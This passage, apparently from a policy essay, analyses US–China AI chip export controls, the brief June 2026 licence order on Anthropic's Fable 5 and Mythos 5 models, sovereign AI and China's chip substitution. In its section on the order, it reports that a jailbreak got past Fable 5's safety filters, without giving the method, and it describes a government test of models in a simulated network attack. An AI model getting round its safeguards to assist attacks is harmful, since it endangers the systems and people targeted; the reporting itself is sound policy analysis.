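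Some details count in the rule's favour. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because BIS says they do not pose the same threat, and BIS will judge each licence application separately. Other details look more like trade policy. Exporters can send chips to an American company's data centre in Malaysia or Brazil without the new licence if they file reports, but they need the licence to supply the company's foreign competitors there. BIS also threatens import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion of the export rules.

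Bessent had pressed for the rule for months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), but Trump's efforts to get on with Xi and other advisers' doubts delayed it. The administration released it hours before Trump and Bessent left for Asia. By then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities accuse of helping to divert chips to China. Politicians of both parties were asking why the Commerce Department had done so little. Trump later lobbied for Huang's return, and Nvidia reinstated him on November 23.

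China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). But on November 24 Beijing extended the minerals pause instead of retaliating, and a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft. Zhao Minghao, an American studies scholar at Fudan University, said Beijing kept a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move went further (Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*).

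Both sides have deadlines to bargain over. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. China's pause on its rare-earth controls ends five weeks before that date, and its pause on gallium controls ends three weeks before.

### The measures against the three tests

The table applies the three tests for drift to the main measures.

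| Measure | Stated aim | New targets | Received for relief | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, October 2022 | Deny China chips for military advantage | More chips in 2023; 140 more organizations in 2024 | Nothing before 2025 | Commerce Department |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Security and US leadership in AI | Licences worldwide, with quotas for most countries | No public price; dropped for the sake of industry and diplomacy | Commerce Department |
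| H20 ban, April 2025 | Keep chips out of Chinese supercomputers | A chip designed to meet the earlier limits | 15% of revenue; officials also linked it to magnets | President and Commerce Department |
| Subsidiaries rule, September 2025 | Prevent diversion | Firms at least half owned by listed companies | Pause in Chinese rare-earth controls | President and Commerce Department |
| H200 licences, December 2025 | Allow sales under security conditions | None; the change loosened the limit | 25% of revenue | President and Commerce Department |
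| Overseas data centres, November 2026 | Stop companies getting round the limits | Rented compute; five more countries | Nothing by the end of November 2026 | White House and Treasury, through Commerce |
| China's mineral ban, December 2024 | National security and non-proliferation | The United States only | Tariff cuts and relief for Chinese subsidiaries | Chinese government |
| China's rare-earth controls, April and October 2025 | National security and non-proliferation | More materials; some foreign-made goods | The same truce | Chinese government |

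The United States widened almost all of its controls, but that is weak evidence that they drifted from their security purpose, because buyers were getting around the earlier limits. The terms on which Washington eased them are much stronger evidence. It accepted revenue in exchange for allowing sales of the H20 and H200 chips, and minerals in exchange for easing the subsidiaries rule. Neither made it less likely that a Chinese weapons designer would get the chips. The evidence is even clearer for the Chinese controls, which Beijing imposed in response to American chip rules and tariffs and suspended when it got concessions.

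Both governments kept some things out of the bargaining. In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, and Trump had not approved Blackwell for China despite Nvidia's lobbying for wider sales. The rule on overseas data centres survived the Shenzhen summit. Trump and Xi also agreed there that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and Bessent said that this was unrelated to the two countries' competition. This is slight evidence that they can make a safety agreement without tying it to chips, though neither side has had to give anything up for it yet.

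### Three explanations of the record

Some argue that Washington turned a security tool into a bargaining tool, because an H200 is as useful to the Chinese military when the US government receives a quarter of the price as when it receives nothing. On this view, the payment does not make a dangerous sale safe, and there is no security reason to charge for a safe one. According to Chatham House, both administrations treated chips as a prize to restrict or to bargain with.

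The administration can reply that BIS refused about three-quarters of the chips that companies asked to sell, and that American weapons contain rare earths. Giving up a modest control on subsidiaries to keep weapons factories running could have been a good trade for US security overall. But that defence changes the purpose of the rule. If officials will exchange a control for any other security benefit, foreign companies cannot know how to avoid it.

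Others think the aim never drifted, because it was strategic advantage from the start. Sullivan called for the largest possible lead before the first rule came out, and the Biden White House wanted the world's AI to run on American technology. The Republican chairmen of two House committees were blunter, praising the controls in a statement published by the House Intelligence Committee for strengthening America's advantage in an "AI Arms Race". On this view, Biden and Trump had the same goal and disagreed about tactics. Selling China second-best chips could serve that goal, since Clayton and colleagues' model predicts that a hub owner will weaken its rivals' alternatives by keeping them supplied.

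This theory best explains the period from 2022 to January 2025, when the rules expanded steadily and nobody sold exemptions. It explains later events less well. If tightening and loosening a limit both count as pursuing advantage, it is hard to imagine a decision that would count against the theory, and a race for AI does not explain an interest in soybeans. The theory also gives other countries little reassurance. BIS's documents cited military advantage, so if the theory is right, a government that believed them in 2022 was mistaken from the start, which is no better than seeing the purpose change later.

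Defenders of a national lead say that safety depends on it. Bessent said in November 2026 that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. A country well ahead can also spend months testing a model without losing its place, which a country level with its rival cannot do. Limits on chips reduce the number of developers who could build something dangerous, so fewer parties have to agree on any safety measure. A small lead may also grow. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026) that AI helps to improve AI, so whoever gets ahead tends to get further ahead.

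That argument would make the chip controls safety measures, but it depends on the leader using its lead to be careful, and the chip rules did not require American companies to do so. Mast's point also weakens the argument, because a Chinese government that expects an American lead to grow has strong reason to race harder. According to the Cairo Review, Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could cause safety catastrophes. He has since become a strong supporter of the controls.

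The H200 decision is also hard to reconcile with the safety argument. A government that believed its lead was protecting the world from dangerous AI would probably not sell part of that lead for 25% of the revenue. Both administrations may have had officials who wanted a lead for safety reasons, but those officials did not control the decision.

Early 2027 will be a useful test of whether the rule works as BIS described it, with Washington granting licences to overseas data centres because they can show that their Chinese customers are harmless. If Washington grants the licences alongside another extension of the gallium pause, it will be much harder to argue that the rule is about the customers.

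## The June 2026 licence order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to get a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, one of which was the best yet at finding and exploiting software flaws. The chip controls fell mainly on China and were justified by military advantage. The reason for this order was much closer to AI safety, and allies lost access along with rivals. The order lasted 18 days. It is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether a government will use a safety control for other purposes, and whether the countries it cuts off will look for alternatives.

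### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters blocked dangerous requests along with many harmless ones that looked similar. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a cyber defence programme.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that it had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. on June 12, according to a company source, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The Commerce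 Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both from everyone. Its older models stayed available.

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that his letter gave no exemption for Fable 5. The organizations that regained access to Mythos 5 were American and ran or defended critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still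 working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including foreign ones.

Washington got safety measures in return. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these promises go well beyond fixing one jailbreak, but all concern AI security. The order therefore did better on the second test for drift than the chip controls, which Washington eased in exchange for revenue and minerals.

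### From selling chips to answering prompts

A chip or a file of model weights can cross a border, but when someone in Paris uses Fable 5, the model stays in a data centre, where it processes their prompt and sends back a reply.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) identified three things the government might try to control: model weights, outputs and access. Weights fit export law best, because anyone with enough computing power can run a copy of them. But a control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign engineers but hardly any of its customers. A control on outputs would cover particular answers, such as working code for an attack, which might count as "technology" under the rules. The June letter went furthest and controlled access to the models, whatever the user asked.

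The order was a new use of export control law. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS power over such use. In November 2026 BIS took the same step for rented chips, again without the authority in the bill.

Commerce made the change through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. It had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a legal journal. One ground it gave in June was a rule about military intelligence services in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It used that rule to require licences for users in Canada and France. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities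 gave officials some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines a further difficulty with applying the order to foreigners inside the United States. Controlled technology counts as exported to them only if someone "releases" it to them, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release. Commerce could answer that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its replies to a huge number of questions. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner compiled software as a release either, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

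The speed of the cutoff mattered more to the people who lost access than the legal theory behind it. Fable 5 was gone within hours, whereas a country that can no longer buy chips keeps the ones it has. The order also gave Washington a little of the panopticon effect. Anthropic had already begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it now promised to give the government its misuse reports before publishing them. Those reports concern attackers, but foreign customers have no say over what goes into them.

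### What officials were worried about

The jailbreak is the best-documented reason for the order. Both sides agree that Amazon's report set off the order, but they disagree about how dangerous the technique was. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said it made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic said it had exposed only a few simple vulnerabilities and one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The company also said that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including an older small model of its own and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If that is right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners did not deny them any of the capabilities described in the report.

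Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result, but it has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion, and nearly 80 security specialists signed a letter asking for the order to be lifted, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. In the government's favour, only the filters separated the public from a model that Anthropic itself calls better than any other at attacking software. Officials who learned of one gap in them on a Thursday night could reasonably have feared a larger one.

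Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, traces the disagreement to two possible tests for imposing a control. The first is whether a model gives an adversary something it could not get elsewhere, and Anthropic has a good case on that test. The second is only whether the model has the dangerous ability. This test is easier to apply and more cautious, since nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. But it would justify many more orders, because nearly every leading model has some ability that an official could call dangerous. The government had not published a standard of either kind.

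The evidence for a Chinese connection is much weaker. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter, who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) adds that it was unclear how the government came to suspect this. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion. The military-intelligence rule in the letter would fit it, but Commerce did not explain what military use it had in mind. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman) mentions a claim that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company, but gives no source.

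Others think the administration was punishing Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had then labelled it a "supply chain risk". EFF, a digital rights group, sees the order as further punishment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities.

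This evidence is circumstantial, and some of what officials did points the other way. They first asked for a voluntary withdrawal, one of them told Politico that the order was "a last resort", and they lifted it within three weeks. On June 26 OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 model, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. That looks more like a general worry about powerful models than a campaign against one company. The old quarrel may still have made officials quicker to distrust Anthropic's assurances, but a single case can't show how much.

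The 1 p.m. demand also suggests that Washington was not targeting its allies. Officials first wanted the models offline for everyone, and turned to export law when the company refused. The United States has no general law that lets the government recall an AI model, so officials used one that restricts access by nationality. Christakis argues similarly in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. On this account, they lost access because the nearest available law applied to foreigners.

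The choice of law still mattered once the government began making exceptions, because American organizations got them first. Commerce had also approved about 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese-linked customers by the month before it blocked Canadians and Germans from using the Anthropic models. Saif Khan, a former Commerce official quoted in Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, called this combination "a gift to China". Few of those chips had been delivered, but it is hard to see a consistent view of the danger behind both decisions.

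### What allies said and what they paid for

European politicians reacted within days. At the G7 summit in Evian, France, President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI firms could lose value if they switched off access like a light, Newsday (2026) reported. The European Commission said security measures should not discriminate against partners. Even political rivals such as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France called for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

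Macron also tried to regain access. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes his talks with the other leaders and the heads of AI companies about letting "trusted partners" use the best models. The talks suggest that his government had not given up on American AI.

European spending is harder to connect to the order. ARY News' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* reports that the Commission had recently announced "gigafactories", or very large AI data centres, and proposed laws to reduce Europe's reliance on American technology companies. Both came before June 12. Euronews (2026) found European governments well short of agreement on how far to go or how much to spend. The order may have helped people who already wanted these programmes, much as American restrictions on uranium helped existing European enrichment companies.

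The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's Sakana advertised a new model as free from "the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls these releases the market's reply. But such models take much longer than a few days to train, so the order may have changed their timing and advertising, though not the decisions to build them.

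Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. These figures measure actual use, but nearly all of the rise must have come before the June order, so price and quality probably explain most of it. OpenRouter makes switching models easy and so attracts people who like to switch, which means the 61% figure likely overstates how many large companies have switched to Chinese models.

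Business customers could keep a backup model ready, which was cheaper than leaving. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute expected every user of AI to conclude that Washington might cut off models from OpenAI and Google too, which would be one more reason to use several suppliers. Suppose a French company earns €100,000 a day from a service built on Fable 5, and a backup on another model would preserve 80% of that and cost €100,000 a year to keep ready. The backup would save €1.44 million in an 18-day stop, so it is worth having if the yearly chance of such a stop is above about 7%. The threshold is about 42% for a three-day stop and 0.3% for a year-long one.

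The June order could easily have raised a company's estimate from near zero to more than 7%. The company would then pay for a backup but keep using Fable 5, so it would be hedging but not yet exiting. A company that thinks Washington would keep a longer ban in place during a serious dispute would need very little convincing to pay for a backup.

### Sovereign AI as a form of exit

A government that wants "sovereign AI" wants control over the AI systems its country depends on. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that people use such terms for anything from complete self-sufficiency to a preference for local suppliers. They would rather ask which parts a country controls.

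Few countries could train a leading model. Woodward and Rogoyski say that the United States and China hold about 90% of the relevant computing power, and that the cost of training a frontier model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country that could train a leading model for €1 billion today would need between €8 billion and €43 billion to train one in three years. China was able to spend 26 years building a satellite navigation system that works as well as GPS, but a country that took even five years to match today's best AI model would end up with one that was badly out of date.

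Running someone else's model is much easier. A government can download open weights and run them in a domestic data centre, and nobody can take that copy back. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think are both built on Qwen. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend this approach along with negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional projects and ordinary cyber security. They warn that most of the best open models are Chinese, and that Beijing could stop its companies from releasing the next generation.

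How much a country gives up depends on what it wants the model for. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. In July 2026, British and American government testers measured part of that gap by running Kimi K3, a new Chinese open-weight model, through a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest American models. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the gap would probably be smaller for customers using the filtered versions.

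An office that wants help with documents or code would therefore lose little by switching to another model, but a power company that wants to find its own weaknesses before attackers do would lose a lot. So Washington has the most leverage over the people with the best defensive reasons to want access. The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. American filters no longer apply to customers who move to a model like it, so a badly run safety control can increase the risk it is meant to reduce.

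A country that stops using American models can still depend on American chips. A European data centre that runs Qwen will probably use Nvidia chips, and under the November rule it might need a licence if it also served Chinese customers. Switching does make a middle power less vulnerable, because a model supplier can cut it off overnight, while a chip supplier can only stop its data centre from growing. But the country remains dependent on the compute chokepoint.

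### Restraint, or a reason to hedge

Much about the order supports its defenders. It covered only two of Anthropic's models. Washington did not ask France or Japan for a trade concession, and it lifted the controls once Anthropic made safety commitments. A hub owner in Clayton and colleagues' model would have taken far more. According to the German Marshall Fund, trust between European and American cyber experts also stayed strong after years of joint operations, although leading voices said the order had pushed allies away and weakened their shared defences.

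The order did much worse on who could decide on a new use. One department acted by private letter, on a contested reading of the law, without published criteria or an exemption for any ally. An official told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. Allies could not have avoided the cut-off by behaving better, because it was not a response to anything they had done. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) it asked for a process that was transparent, fair and set out in law.

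I think the criticism matters more for whether allies stay, because they have to plan for a future administration as well as this one. The short stop limits the damage and should keep most companies from doing more than arranging a backup. But Washington showed that it could cut off a model worldwide in an afternoon, and it could do so again for reasons unrelated to safety. Europeans faced a similar problem with GPS and built Galileo even after the United States had stopped degrading the signal. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that Washington will go on to let different countries have different versions of the same American models.

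The June order is seriously flawed as an experiment because Americans lost Fable 5 too, so researchers can't compare the foreigners who lost it with users who kept it. Mythos 5 comes closer to allowing a comparison, because some American organizations regained it after June 26 while foreign partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting on June 30. New Chinese models also came out the day after the order and again in July, and some customers would have tried them even without the order.

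Contract renewals would be a better test. American and foreign customers went through the same interruption, but only the foreign ones have to worry that the next order will cut them off while Americans keep access. If foreign customers move more of their business to other suppliers than American customers do, fear of Washington is a likely reason. If both groups move about equally, they are probably reacting to price, quality or losing a model for 18 days.

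## Evidence on China's replacement of restricted chips

Chinese companies have had four years to look for alternatives to American suppliers, a step Anthropic's foreign customers may only now be considering. Since October 2022, US export controls have cut off their legal access to one American AI chip after another, and Beijing wants them to buy Chinese chips instead. The controls may have sped up that switch while leaving China with much less computing power in the meantime.

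The domestic share of China's chips is a poor measure of how much export controls increase Chinese production or reduce China's total supply. Suppose that without controls Chinese companies would have bought 10 million chips, 1 million of them Chinese-made, and that with controls they get 4 million, 2 million of them Chinese-made. The controls raise the domestic share from 10% to 50%, but they only double Chinese output, and they leave the country with 60% fewer chips.

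### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and its Ascend line is the main substitute for Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make about 5.9 million. Because the chips differ in speed, Epoch AI also converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's processing power by that of Nvidia's H100. By this measure, it estimates that Huawei will make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output would then be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's range of estimates.

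The gap is smaller for running models than for training them. The Ascend 950DT, due at the end of 2026, does about half as many operations per second as an H100 but moves data in and out of memory about as fast. Memory speed often limits how fast a trained model can generate answers. If the chip sells for $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it will match Nvidia's far more powerful B300, at $40,000, on memory speed per dollar. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* likewise describes real competition in chips for running models but not for training them.

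SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the newest Ascend chips without extreme-ultraviolet machines, which it cannot buy. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get past a process equivalent to 5 nanometres this decade.

SMIC also wastes more silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that its 7-nanometre-class lines produce substantially fewer working dies per wafer than TSMC's, a die being one piece of silicon cut from the wafer. Defects fall roughly at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the share of dies that work is

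e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Huawei cut its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C to about 400 in the 950. If D were 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, 26% of the larger dies would work and 45% of the smaller ones, so each wafer would give about 70% more usable silicon.

SMIC probably has enough capacity for Huawei even with these losses. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts its advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, by a conservative estimate, and calculates that Huawei needs at most 20,000 of them to make Ascend dies by the million. High-bandwidth memory is much scarcer. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 output by where the memory comes from:

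| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | A slower type that Chinese factories can supply | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips therefore need foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese memory makers expand 18-fold from the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That would be between half and four-fifths of Nvidia's current output, but still far below Nvidia's output in 2030.

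### Where China's computing power comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up every source in April 2026 and reached a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Rented in overseas data centres | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 16% |

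ChinaTalk puts the total at 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese-designed chips provide about half of the computing power in China, but not all of them are made entirely there. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-designed share, and according to Epoch AI, a teardown of its Ascend 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

The smuggling estimate is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of the AI compute in China at the end of 2025 would have been smuggled.

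In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's total. ChinaTalk used a new model, so the drop from its earlier estimate of 36% does not mean that Chinese companies gave up renting. Because rented chips sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, they make up a third of the compute that China could use to train its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

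The Institute for Progress forecast that China's compute would rise from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with the rented part growing from 1 million to 2.8 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The Institute used this forecast to estimate that renting would supply nearly a third of China's compute and smuggling another 7%, Hindustan Times reported. The forecast came before the November rule on overseas data centres, which could cut the rented part sharply.

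About 65% of the 8.8 million would be American designs, so Chinese designs would supply at most 35%, close to ChinaTalk's 32% in April. But 35% would be about 3 million H100-equivalents, more than three times ChinaTalk's figure for Chinese-designed chips. The two groups count differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that China can build many more chips and still depend almost as much on American ones, as long as it keeps getting them.

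China's total compute is also growing fast, according to a forecast by the research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur cited in Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. The rest of the world's compute is probably growing faster. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone exceeds the 20 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk gives as the total so far from all leading chip designers.

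### How Nvidia lost its Chinese customers

Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI compute market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In October 2025 Jensen Huang said, "We went from 95% market share to 0%." Tom's Hardware's *Blackwell GPU's exclusion from high-level trade talks highlights deepening AI ecosystem rift* reported this and that Beijing was understood to be discouraging companies from buying Nvidia chips.

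Huang wanted looser controls, so he had reason to make the loss sound complete. His figure of zero referred only to new legal sales. Chinese companies still had the Nvidia chips they had already bought, and they continued to rent others abroad. The figure was also out of date a year later, when Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of chips in China between August and October 2026. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for the year, an average of $3 billion a quarter, so Nvidia was not far behind in those three months, before it stopped shipping the H200.

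By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips before Washington banned them in April 2025. Huawei was already selling Ascend chips and Beijing was already promoting self-sufficiency, so most buyers evidently preferred a weakened Nvidia chip to the local alternative. Washington reversed the ban in July, but sales did not resume. Epoch AI notes that China then restricted H20 imports itself. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, the ban had alarmed Beijing, and officials began pushing companies towards Chinese chips.

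Beijing also made Chinese chips cheaper to use. MForum.ru's *Huawei ожидает, что выручка от ИИ-чипов в 2026 году вырастет* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, lists direct subsidies, orders to state companies to favour Huawei, and rebates of up to half the electricity bill for data centres that use Chinese chips. The rebate helps offset the chips' lower energy efficiency. At the full rate, it would cancel the extra electricity cost of a chip that needs twice as much electricity for the same work. MForum.ru also gives an estimate that Huawei could take 50% to 60% of China's AI chip market in 2026. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expected both companies to gain more.

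Eric Xu, a Huawei chairman, said in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. He admitted they were slower than imports but said customers could count on getting them. Xu has a commercial interest in this argument, but a government that had watched Washington ban chip sales, permit them and ban them again would make the same one. He also said that Huawei could not meet demand even at home and had only a few foreign customers. Few other countries that want to stop relying on Nvidia can yet turn to Huawei, so China's progress has done little so far to reduce Washington's leverage over them.

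### Companies that lost their American suppliers

The best statistical evidence on switching comes from company records. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a New York Fed staff report, looked up 732 Chinese organizations on three US export control lists in a database of who supplies whom and found 358 American suppliers with listed customers. They compared these suppliers, from three years before a customer's listing to three years after, with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

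Suppliers stopped selling controlled goods to listed customers, as the law required, but they also pulled back from unlisted Chinese companies. Broken relationships with unlisted Chinese customers rose by 50% to 75%, and new relationships with Chinese customers fell by 60% to 68%. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared an unlisted buyer would pass the goods on to a listed one or be listed next. European banks had dropped small clients with Iranian business for a similar reason. An unlisted Chinese company that loses its American supplier has as much reason to look for a Chinese one as a listed company does.

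Listed Chinese companies made up for lost American suppliers by finding new Chinese ones. They also bought more from foreign suppliers that the American rules did not cover, and those suppliers' revenues rose. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, which sold more machines to Chinese chipmakers until the Dutch government restricted its exports under American pressure. Some of the early switching was therefore from one foreign supplier to another, which did not make China more self-sufficient.

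American suppliers did not find new customers at home or in allied countries within three years. When a customer was listed, their shares fell about 2.5% more than market movements would explain, an average loss of $857 million in market value and $130 billion in all. Their revenue and employment also fell. A country that uses its companies as a chokepoint therefore imposes some of the cost on them, although Nvidia's fast-growing data-centre revenue suggests that the most successful supplier could afford it.

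The study covers listings across telecoms, transport and electronics, and its supply records end in 2023, before most of the switch in AI chips. It is good evidence that the controls broke supply relationships, but weaker evidence that they caused the move to Chinese suppliers. Washington tended to list companies that Beijing was already backing, such as Huawei and SMIC, and these might have switched anyway.

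### What China had already planned

China set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and launched its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. Neither was a response to American chip controls. Huawei first released CANN, the software that programmers use to run AI on Ascend chips, in 2018. These efforts support Stuster's view that a rising power would want its own networks whether or not anyone had threatened it.

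The United States had also used chips as a weapon well before October 2022. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and soon halted its main operations. President Trump, then in trade talks with Beijing, intervened, and the department lifted the ban in July after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty. The department added the memory maker Jinhua to the Entity List, which restricts exports, in October 2018 and Huawei in May 2019.

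Chinese officials and companies learned from the ZTE case in 2018 that Washington could stop a large company in weeks, and that the president might bargain over it. A study that uses 2022 as its baseline counts their response to ZTE as part of the existing trend, and so understates the effect of American coercion. A 2014 baseline avoids this but makes it hard to separate the effect of the controls from that of the AI boom, which would have raised Chinese chip sales in any case.

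Chinese companies' chip purchases help show what China's plans achieved. After eight years of industrial policy, Nvidia still had about 90% of the market. The plans had paid for factories and engineers, but companies that needed to train models kept buying the best chips they could get. Export controls cut off the best chips, and Beijing's restrictions then cut off most of the rest. Huawei now has orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and the price of its Ascend 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20%.

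Those customers also help Huawei improve. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but failed, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. It later worked with Huawei on V4, which it released in April 2026 and designed to run well on Ascend. Epoch AI thinks such work could strengthen Huawei's software the way Nvidia's was strengthened, with leading developers finding faults and the chip maker fixing them. If so, the controls are sending Huawei demanding customers, which industrial policy had not done.

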